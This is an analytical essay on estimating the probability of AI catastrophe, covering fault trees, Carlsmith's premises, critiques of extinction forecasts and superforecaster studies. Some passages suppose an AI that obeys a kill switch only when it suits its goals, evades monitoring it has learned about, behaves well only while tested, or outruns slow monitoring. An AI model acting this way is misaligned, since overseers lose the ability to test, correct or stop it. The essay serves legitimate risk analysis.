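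The two models in which AI reduced the expected damage, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies, also look doubtful. The simulated experts argued that 2025 systems would get in skilled attackers' way. They also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, even one, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average is:

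(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With limits of 1 and 40 and a most likely value of 10, the estimate is 13.5. Narrowing the limits to 5 and 15 lowers it to 10. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage all fell by that proportion, the expected damage would fall by almost 60 percent, even though the most likely values had stayed the same.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and recommend them mainly for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. They also model only financial damage from familiar crimes, and they assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their own methods in response. Anyone estimating the risk of human extinction would lack most of the crime reports and past cases that made even these rough numbers possible.

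### How well fault trees suit AI

Barrett and Baum were optimistic about using engineering methods to analyse a superintelligence catastrophe. They argued that the task isn't fundamentally different from analysing other technological disasters, since both involve events, conditions and interactions between people and machines. That is a good argument for drawing a fault tree, but estimating its probabilities is harder because an AI system differs from a valve or a pump in ways that affect them.

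An engineer can divide a power network into generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI system this way. Its abilities come from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and it has no separate component for honesty with a known failure rate. Developers also keep retraining their systems, so a rate measured on one version may not apply to the next.

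No one can list every way an AI system might fail. Engineers also overlook ways a pump can fail, but unlike a pump, an AI system pursuing a goal might search for and find a route that the fault tree omits. It probably becomes more likely to do so as it becomes more capable. Analysts can add a catch-all branch for "other" failures, but that doesn't help them estimate the branch's probability.

A safeguard may also work less well on the systems where it is most needed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI system obeys its controllers' commands, including a kill switch, only when obeying doesn't interfere with its own goals. The switch would look reliable if it were tested only when the system's goals didn't conflict with obeying.

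In the power grid example, monitoring failed 10 percent of the time, whoever was behind the attack. Suppose that figure is right for criminals, but a system with harmful aims has learned how the monitoring works and evades it 60 percent of the time. The total then rises from 1.9 to about 7 percent. An analyst can represent this in a fault tree by giving monitoring a separate failure rate on each branch. But the higher rate is very hard to measure, because a system that can recognise a test could behave well until it ends.

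In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against fault trees partly because some accidents happen without any part failing. They also decided against multiplying probabilities, because there is no agreed list of steps toward losing control of AI, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of whether a system is inclined to misbehave. Instead, they used three methods that examine how people, rules and machines control one another, and applied them to an imaginary AI company based on public documents.

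In that company, monitoring can take 30 minutes to respond, and an AI agent that writes and runs code can do a lot in that time, so the monitoring could work as designed and still be too late. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone with authority to expand the use of a new model but nobody with authority to restrict it, though companies may have such a person without saying so.

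These methods give no probabilities, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn the company differently and found different hazards. But analysts can use them to find events to include in a fault tree. For example, an analyst who knows about the 30-minute delay can add "the agent finishes before monitoring responds" as a basic event, and testers can measure how often it happens.

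## The case against relying on the final number

Stage multiplication, path counting and fault trees combine estimates without making them more accurate. If nobody knows how likely an AI system is to develop harmful aims, putting a guess into a correct formula only produces another guess. Carlsmith's totals ranged from 1 to 40 percent from the same six premises. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such totals.

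### Narayanan and Kapoor's critique

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government owes people a justification for limiting their freedom, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one unless it has a basis. They consider three possible bases: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

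An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. People have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

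A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

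The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and informed people's judgements differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections carries over to predicting AI extinction, so past accuracy may not show whom to trust. They also argue that scoring forecasts can't expose people who exaggerate small risks.

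Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so the two differ only on very unlikely events. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first could be expected to have the better score. This assumes a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises forecasters more the less likely they thought the actual outcome was.

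Comparing two forecasters takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because luck then affects their scores almost equally. Roughly 100,000 questions are enough, or about 1,000 if every question is about an event with a true probability below 1 percent. A tournament designed this way could therefore catch someone who inflates small risks, though it still wouldn't show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

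Early results from the 2022 tournament support doubts about using past accuracy. In 2025 the organisers scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on existential risk.

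Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor think the logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives forecasters an infinite penalty if an event they gave no chance happens.

The point about scoring is weak. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 percent gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent, which is also the right probability to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. One such reason is that forecasters might underestimate AI progress. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI only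 a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Underestimating progress could make the first step of a chained scenario look too unlikely, though it doesn't prove that they underestimated the risk of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy. They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects if the questions are clear enough to score.

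### Later versions of the critique

Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. A government weighing costs against benefits must also predict what each policy would do, and they argue that nobody even knows whether some restrictions would raise or lower the risk. For example, allowing only a few companies to build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one model could affect every product that relied on it.

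They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth until better measurements settled the matter. They contrast it with nuclear war, where they think more observation would settle much less.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputed the distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, with two skilled groups differing tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project also recalled early 2020, when some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions. One well-chosen example can't show how often speculative warnings come true, but the AI Futures Project is right that not knowing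 the risk is no reason to assume safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help whether or not the risk is large, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they also say in their 2024 essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in the comments that Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly be confident of this if the risk was so hard to estimate.

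*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, relies less on the problems with forecasting than its authors' earlier work did. It argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It estimates that restricting the most capable models would delay wide access to similar abilities by a few months at most, and it favours working on defences instead, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. This argument doesn't require a probability of extinction, but it does require estimates of how fast other developers will catch up and how well the defences will work.

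Other researchers have found problems with the inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four components, but reports no known expert estimates of them and makes no predictions. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list all the possible outcomes of advanced AI or assign them probabilities. It still proposes estimating the probability and cost of particular imagined disasters, much as an insurer would.

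### When the argument itself may be wrong

An estimate also depends on the reasoning behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, they add the risk that remains if it is flawed:

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

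Suppose a chained scenario gives a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe. There is a 5 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and in that case the risk is 10 percent:

0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595

The total is about 0.6 percent, six times the original estimate, and 84 percent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the chain's own probabilities more precise would hardly change the total.

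Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Work on AI risk contains errors too. Barrett and Baum give contradictory accounts of containment in their model, and Cappelen and colleagues make slips in calculation.

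The chance that an argument contains a flaw grows with the number of steps. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of creating a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. If an AI scenario had six steps, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one would be 26 percent.

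Two researchers found a flaw in the safety case for a particle accelerator that had already been running for five years. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if it hadn't, nobody would be alive to notice. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument for safety can therefore still reach a true conclusion, so the risk if the argument is flawed has to be estimated separately.

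The formula can also lower an estimate, because it moves the total toward what the risk would be if the argument were flawed. The table shows this with that risk held at 10 percent and the chance of a flaw at 5 percent.

| Estimate from the argument | Total | Share of the total from the flawed case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 84% |
| 5% | 5.25% | 10% |
| 90% | 86% | 0.6% |

A 5 percent chance of error makes little difference to the two higher estimates, but a reader who thought the 90 percent argument had a 40 percent chance of being flawed would reduce the total to 58 percent. The correction has its largest proportional effect on very small probabilities. For example, a long list of conditions might give humanity a 0.1 percent chance of surviving. If there is a 5 percent chance that the list is wrong, and survival is 90 percent likely in that case, the overall chance of survival rises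 to 4.6 percent.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this about particle accelerators, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can supply the estimate, since it concerns what happens when the model is wrong. In the first example, varying this risk from 1 to 50 percent moves the total from 0.15 to 2.6 percent. The formula gives good reason to distrust the 0.1 percent estimate but doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

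A second, independent argument can help. If two arguments both led to an estimate of 0.1 percent and each had an independent 5 percent chance of being flawed, both would be flawed only 0.25 percent of the time, and the total probability would be about 0.12 percent. In practice, two arguments about AI may share an assumption, such as that safety tests on today's models are evidence about much stronger ones, and both will fail if that assumption is wrong.

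### In defence of rough numbers

Carlsmith agrees that readers should hold his numbers "very lightly", and says that he hasn't defined his premises precisely enough for a real forecasting contest. He still thinks the numbers communicate his best guesses better than phrases such as "significant risk", which one person might use for a 0.1 percent risk and another for a 40 percent risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent, which bewildered experts. But without her number, they could not have seen how far her idea of optimism was from theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor also used a number in their response, saying that 15 percent was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism.

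Carlsmith also argues that people's actions often express bets about the future even if they make no forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. On cost alone, the rule is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.2 percent:

10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.002

A government that rejects the rule on cost grounds is acting as if the chance is below 0.2 percent. It only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that threshold, not estimate it exactly. A range as wide as 1 to 40 percent would be good enough for this decision, because every figure in it favours the rule. However, the 0.1 percent estimate and its corrected value of 0.6 percent support opposite choices. A government might also reject the rule because it restricts people's freedom, which the calculation leaves out.

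*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned against the launch. They too lacked large statistical trials, and the paper argues that people have to use rough and disputed probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. The comparison supports acting on imperfect evidence, but the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and there is nothing similar to inspect for several steps in an AI catastrophe.

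Regulators who set a limit on risk also need numbers. Jackson and colleagues note that companies' safety rules use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon, and that these are too vague to enforce consistently. Because a whole model of catastrophe is so hard to check, a regulator might instead limit something measurable, such as the share of staged escape attempts that a company's monitoring misses.

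### Comparing steps without trusting the total

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against using an overall probability alone to justify restrictive laws, but their case doesn't rule out comparing the steps. Suppose one measure would halve the chance that monitoring fails, and another would cut the chance of harmful aims by a tenth. If neither affects the other steps, the first halves the probability of the scenario and the second lowers it by a tenth, whether that probability is 0.1 percent or 40 percent. To compare the measures, an analyst needs evidence for the two reductions but doesn't need to know the overall probability.

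Comparing the listed steps is less useful if most of the danger lies outside the scenario. In the example with a 0.1 percent estimate and a total of 0.6 percent, halving the probability of one step cuts the total risk by only 8 percent. With a 5 percent estimate and the same chance of a flaw, it cuts the total by about 45 percent. An analyst who finds a very low probability may therefore do more good by looking for mistakes and missing routes to catastrophe than by comparing steps.

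The objections to forecasting also apply to some steps more than others. There is no reference class for how humanity would respond to a trillion-dollar AI disaster. But people can score forecasts of AI capabilities, and testers can measure how often monitoring misses a staged attack, though a system that detects the test may behave differently. Multiplying the steps' probabilities into one number hides these differences in the evidence.

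Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under a range of conditions, even if nobody can estimate the final probability precisely. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range and describing the evidence and its strength. In the made-up three-step example, a policymaker would learn more from hearing how widely the figure for harmful aims could vary, and why, than from the 3 percent total.

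## Do forecasters allow for links between the steps?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect multiplying the stages to give low answers, partly because people don't raise their estimates for later steps enough when they suppose the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith and Kaufman think a careful forecaster can make that adjustment. Several groups have answered Carlsmith's questions or close variants, and their answers give some evidence about who is right.

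### How much a hidden link can matter

Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile world, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90 percent chance of happening. In a robust world, each has a 10 percent chance. An analyst who doesn't know which world we live in would give each step 50 percent on average, and multiplying six of those averages gives 1.6 percent. Working through the two worlds separately gives a total 17 times higher:

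0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

The chain rule also gives 27 percent if the analyst enters the right conditional probabilities. Once the first step has happened, there is a 90 percent chance that the world is fragile, so the second step's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. The probability is 89 percent for the third step and about 90 percent for each of the last three.

An analyst who sees that the later steps deserve more than 50 percent, but raises them only to 65, still gets a total of only 5.8 percent, which is too low. Ignoring weak links causes little error, though. If the two worlds gave each step 60 and 40 percent instead of 90 and 10, the true total would be 2.5 percent, not far above 1.6.

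### The Good Judgment study

The largest set of answers to Carlsmith's own questions comes from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, gave the forecasting company Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review his report and estimate its probabilities.

Twenty-one superforecasters answered separately in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and change their answers, and other superforecasters could join in. After a last round of changes in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecast.

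| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
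| **Product of the figures above** | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| **Overall answer** | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less worried about the last three. His probabilities for the last three multiply to 25 percent, while theirs, from May 2023, multiply to 0.5 percent. If they had kept their first three probabilities and adopted his last three, the product of all six would have been 10 percent.

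The forecasters' overall answer in May 2023 was five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. This gap doesn't have to be a mistake, because the product of the medians needn't match the median of the forecasters' own products, even if everyone multiplies correctly. But it resembles the error Yudkowsky describes, in which people give a higher answer when they judge the whole outcome than when they multiply its parts.

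Multiplying the median estimates for each step can give a much lower or higher figure than the median of the forecasters' totals. If one forecaster gives two steps probabilities of 10 and 10 percent, another 20 and 90, and a third 90 and 20, their totals are 1, 18 and 18 percent. The median total is 18 percent, but the median for each step is 20 percent, and multiplying those gives only 4 percent. If the three answers were instead 90 and 10, 10 and 90, and 50 and 50, the median total would be 9 percent and the product of the medians 25 percent.

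The gap ran the other way in September 2022, when the product of the medians was three times the overall answer. Good Judgment released the individual forecasts from that round, so we can multiply each person's own figures. For the 18 people who gave a number for every premise and for the total, the median product is 0.2 percent, close to their median overall answer of 0.3 percent. Most of the apparent gap came from multiplying the medians. We can't run the same check on the May 2023 medians, so we can't tell from their fivefold gap whether the superforecasters neglected links between the steps.

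The last premise shows how unstable these medians can be. In the first round, nine people thought disempowerment was at least 95 percent likely to be an existential catastrophe, and eight put the chance at 20 percent or less. When a group is this divided, a few people changing sides can move the median a long way. Carlsmith also regards this premise as largely a matter of ethics and sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

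### Did multiplying change their answers?

Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters directly about the multiple-stage fallacy. It warned that they might fail to condition on the earlier premises or might avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked whether multiplying the probabilities of the premises gave a significantly different overall probability from the one they would have given directly.

The published figures suggest that most forecasters calculated their overall probability by multiplying their estimates for the six steps, and didn't judge it separately. Of the 17 superforecasters whose totals we can fairly compare, 13 gave a total that matches the product of their six estimates, apart from rounding. One of these totals was 0.000009 percent, which is unlikely to be an intuitive guess. Totals calculated this way can't show whether multiplying misled the forecasters.

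Three of the other four gave a total higher than their product, and one gave a lower total, 12 percent instead of 16. For one of the three the difference was modest, 5 percent instead of 2.8. The other two differences were enormous:

| Forecaster | Last three premises | Product of all six | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |

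Both people gave overall answers close to their figures for the last premises. They may have estimated each event's probability from today's standpoint, without supposing that the earlier events had happened. If so, multiplying their figures counts the same doubts again at every step, and their overall answers are better guides to what they believed than the products are.

Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers, show a similar pattern. Nine of them gave all six probabilities and a total, and eight of those totals roughly match the product of the six. The exception was the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a total of 65 percent although his six probabilities multiply to 44 percent. Like Soares, he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he already expected catastrophe. The people who correct for the fallacy may therefore be mainly those who dislike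 the low answer they get by multiplying.

### A different question about the same risk

The superforecasters also answered questions that didn't split the risk into premises. In May 2023 they gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070. They gave a 6 percent chance that, if it did, loss of control over it would cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. Together these imply a probability of 2.4 percent, compared with 1 percent for Carlsmith's scenario.

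The higher figure doesn't show that splitting the question lowered the answer. Carlsmith's scenario has to finish by 2070, while the direct question runs to 2200. The direct question also covers more routes to catastrophe, because it doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of earlier damage. Both differences should raise the answer, but the totals don't show whether they explain all of the increase.

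The starting points differ too. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80 percent chance of existing by 2070, but AGI only 40 percent. An APS system has to beat the best people only at some tasks that bring power, so it may arrive sooner, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap. Superforecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament were also sensitive to wording. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but in a later survey gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070.

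In a better test, one randomly chosen group would give the six probabilities and another would give the total, using the same definitions and deadline. Good Judgment's study didn't do this, and its participants saw Carlsmith's argument before they answered.

Carlsmith moved only a little toward the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such distant questions. But he accepted that their lower estimates were evidence against his own view, since he would have become more confident if they had been higher.

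### Do pessimists give high answers to everything?

In 2023 a blogger who thought that people underestimate the links between steps tested the idea using estimates from Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six premises, the blogger calculated whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give a high probability to the other. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If each correlation had an independent even chance of being positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time.

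The blogger warned readers to trust this calculation "almost not at all". The pairs aren't independent, because one person who gives high answers throughout pushes all 15 correlations up. The blogger had also left out one reviewer and filled in missing figures for Soares, who had given a single figure of 95 percent for some groups of premises. Splitting those figures evenly gave him at least 97 percent for five premises. The blogger admitted that the post might have left out the result if it had pointed the other way.

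A person whose answers are consistently high or low hasn't necessarily ignored the links between the steps. Two reviewers could each condition every estimate correctly on the earlier steps, and the pessimist would still give higher probabilities for most premises than the optimist.

The correlations do matter to a reader who wants to combine the reviewers' views. Each reviewer describes a different possible world, so the reader is like the analyst who doesn't know whether the world is fragile or robust. Ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a probability for each of the six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6 percent. Multiplying each person's answers first and then averaging the ten products gives 10.6 percent. For 20 of the superforecasters in the first round, the two methods give 0.9 and 1.5 percent.

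Averaging the totals is the better method if the reader thinks one of these people is roughly right but doesn't know which, because it keeps each person's estimates together. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 70 percent of the 10.6, so the result depends heavily on how seriously the reader takes them.

### Bates's 1.6 percent

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates used a similar set of answers to argue that most estimates of AI risk are too high. He entered the essay in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if people build AGI. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. He based his questions on Carlsmith's premises, but he assumed that AGI would be built, dropped the 2070 deadline, and distinguished an AI that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately uses to cause a catastrophe.

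Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2 percent when asked directly for the risk from an AI that escapes control. Multiplying their average answers to the separate steps gave 18.7 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Bates thought the two methods agreed fairly well. The direct answers were higher in both cases, as Yudkowsky would predict, but because Bates multiplied averages, the gap could also arise if people who gave high probabilities for one step tended to give them for the others.

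He then simulated 5,000 forecasters. For each one, a computer picked a respondent at random for each question, took that person's answer, and multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this technique to estimate how likely humanity is to be alone in the universe.

About half of Bates's simulated forecasters put the risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty put it at 50 percent or more. A single low answer makes a forecaster's product small, because multiplying by other probabilities can't raise it. The geometric mean of the 5,000 products, which is the 5,000th root of all of them multiplied together, was 1.6 percent.

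Bates treated the steps as independent, so a simulated forecaster might combine an optimist's view of whether safety is difficult with a pessimist's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system. He acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and thought a better statistician could fix it.

Fixing it would change the spread of the results but not the 1.6 percent, because the geometric mean of the products always equals the product of the steps' geometric means, however the answers are matched up. The earlier example with two kinds of world shows what this implies.

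| | Steps drawn separately | Steps kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values for each step | 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% |
| Ordinary average of the products | 1.6% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of the products | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Linking the steps makes catastrophe 17 times more likely but leaves the geometric mean unchanged, so the geometric mean is the wrong figure to use for the probability of catastrophe. If half of all possible worlds have a 53 percent risk and the other half have almost none, a person who doesn't know which world they live in faces a risk of about 27 percent.

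The ordinary average of Bates's simulated forecasts was much higher than the geometric mean, perhaps around 15 percent, he said. Keeping each respondent's answers together could have raised the average further. Bates recognised that a few very dangerous worlds balance the many fairly safe ones, and he asked readers not to put too much weight on the 1.6 percent. His advice to find out which kind of world we live in still makes sense if that number is wrong, but his claim that people have overestimated the risk almost tenfold depends on choosing the geometric mean.

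### Carlsmith's chain in 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 52 percent chance that, by 2070, it would be feasible to build APS systems and there would be strong incentives to do so. These are his first two premises, and both now look close to true.

The OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture shows that AI can already outdo people at some research and carry out long plans. METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which is relevant to the strategic awareness that an APS system also needs. Four leading companies were already using those agents in their own work, which is good evidence of strong incentives.

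AI systems have also become very good at prediction, which any planner needs. ForecastBench tests this with questions from prediction markets and from public data such as economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that an AI system now ranks above superforecasters on the market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that people and AI systems haven't yet answered the same questions at the same time under the same rules. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters, but even a near tie would support Carlsmith's first premise.

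If both premises are true and his other figures stay the same, the total is:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

This is about 10 percent, almost double his original answer. Some doubt remains about whether any current system fully meets his definition, but it makes little difference, because the total is still 8 percent if each of the two premises is given 90 percent.

The same change has very different effects on other people's estimates. The table applies it to the superforecasters' medians and to the estimates of three reviewers of Carlsmith's report: Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Neel Nanda and the philosopher David Wallace.

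| Forecaster | Original product | If the first two premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (May 2023 medians) | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |

Wallace's overall risk estimate was much lower than Carlsmith's, mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, his remaining figures imply twice as much risk as Carlsmith's. Assuming feasibility hardly changes the superforecasters' estimates, because they already expected the early premises to hold and thought people would prevent the worst outcomes anyway.

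### Should the later steps move too?

If forecasters conditioned correctly, learning only that the first two premises are true gives them no reason to change their probabilities for the other four. Carlsmith's 40 percent probability that safety will be difficult already assumes that APS systems are feasible and that there are strong incentives to build them. Raising it just because both have come true would count the same evidence twice.

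But people who learn that a premise is true also learn when it came true and what the systems are like, and Carlsmith's figures average over many possibilities. Suppose that in a fifth of the futures he had in mind, APS systems arrived before 2030, leaving little time for research, and safety was 60 percent likely to be difficult. In the rest, they arrived later and the figure was 35 percent. The average is 40 percent, as in his report. Someone who learns that the systems arrived early should use 60 percent instead, which raises the total from 10 to 15 percent.

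Evidence about the AI systems could instead lower the figure. Someone who agrees with Adelstein that ordinary training will keep AI models friendly might cut the 40 percent to 25, which would lower the total to about 6 percent. Carlsmith had become more worried by 2022. Assuming the first two premises are true, raising his difficulty, damage and disempowerment figures by a fifth each gives 17 percent.

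Wallace has a more specific reason to reconsider. He suspected that people would learn to build such systems only by also learning to understand their goals, and he doubted that developers would ever use anything as crude as training data to instil goals. But developers built today's most capable systems by training them on data, and still understand their inner workings poorly. If these systems make the first premise true, his reasoning for putting difficulty at 30 percent no longer holds, and the figure should probably rise.

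The blogger who studied the reviewers argues more broadly that if the early steps surprised a forecaster, that is evidence in favour of rivals who predicted them, even if the forecaster doesn't understand the rivals' reasoning. A trader who has lost money betting against the market on three different companies should be wary of doing so on a fourth, however good the reasons seem. The post also cites a theorem that an idealised reasoner comes to trust a simple source of claims almost completely after enough of them prove right. But the theorem concerns an endless series of claims, and doesn't establish how much a forecaster should trust someone who has been right twice.

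The argument also depends on what other people predicted. Many expected rapid AI progress but not catastrophe, and they gain as much credit from the first two premises as the pessimists do. Only evidence about the later steps can separate the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, together with people more worried about AI. Sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. If METR's findings led superforecasters to double their figures for serious damage and disempowerment, to 50 and 10 percent, the product of their estimates for all the steps would rise from 0.3 to 1.2 percent, still about an eighth of Carlsmith's.

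## Does splitting an event into parts change how likely people judge it?

Psychologists have tested this mostly on problems whose answers they knew or could calculate. They showed some people a whole event and others the same event in parts, then compared the two groups' answers. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked against a known answer.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They gave 93 people a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would cause. The tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. These groups should have added the missing branches' share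 of failures to "all other problems", but they added less than half of it.

| Group shown a shortened tree | People | Missing branches | "Other" should be | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

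People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "other". The students therefore moved only 16 percent of the failures from the missing branches to "other" in one case and 28 percent in the second. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. For example, when ignition and two other branches were missing, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the shortened tree moved 41 percent of the missing failures to "other", judged against 13 mechanics who saw the full tree. That was more than twice as much as students did with the same shortened tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

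A student might reasonably assume that a printed diagram includes the main causes, even though the instructions said it was probably incomplete. The mechanics had less reason to assume this, because they knew how often ignitions fail.

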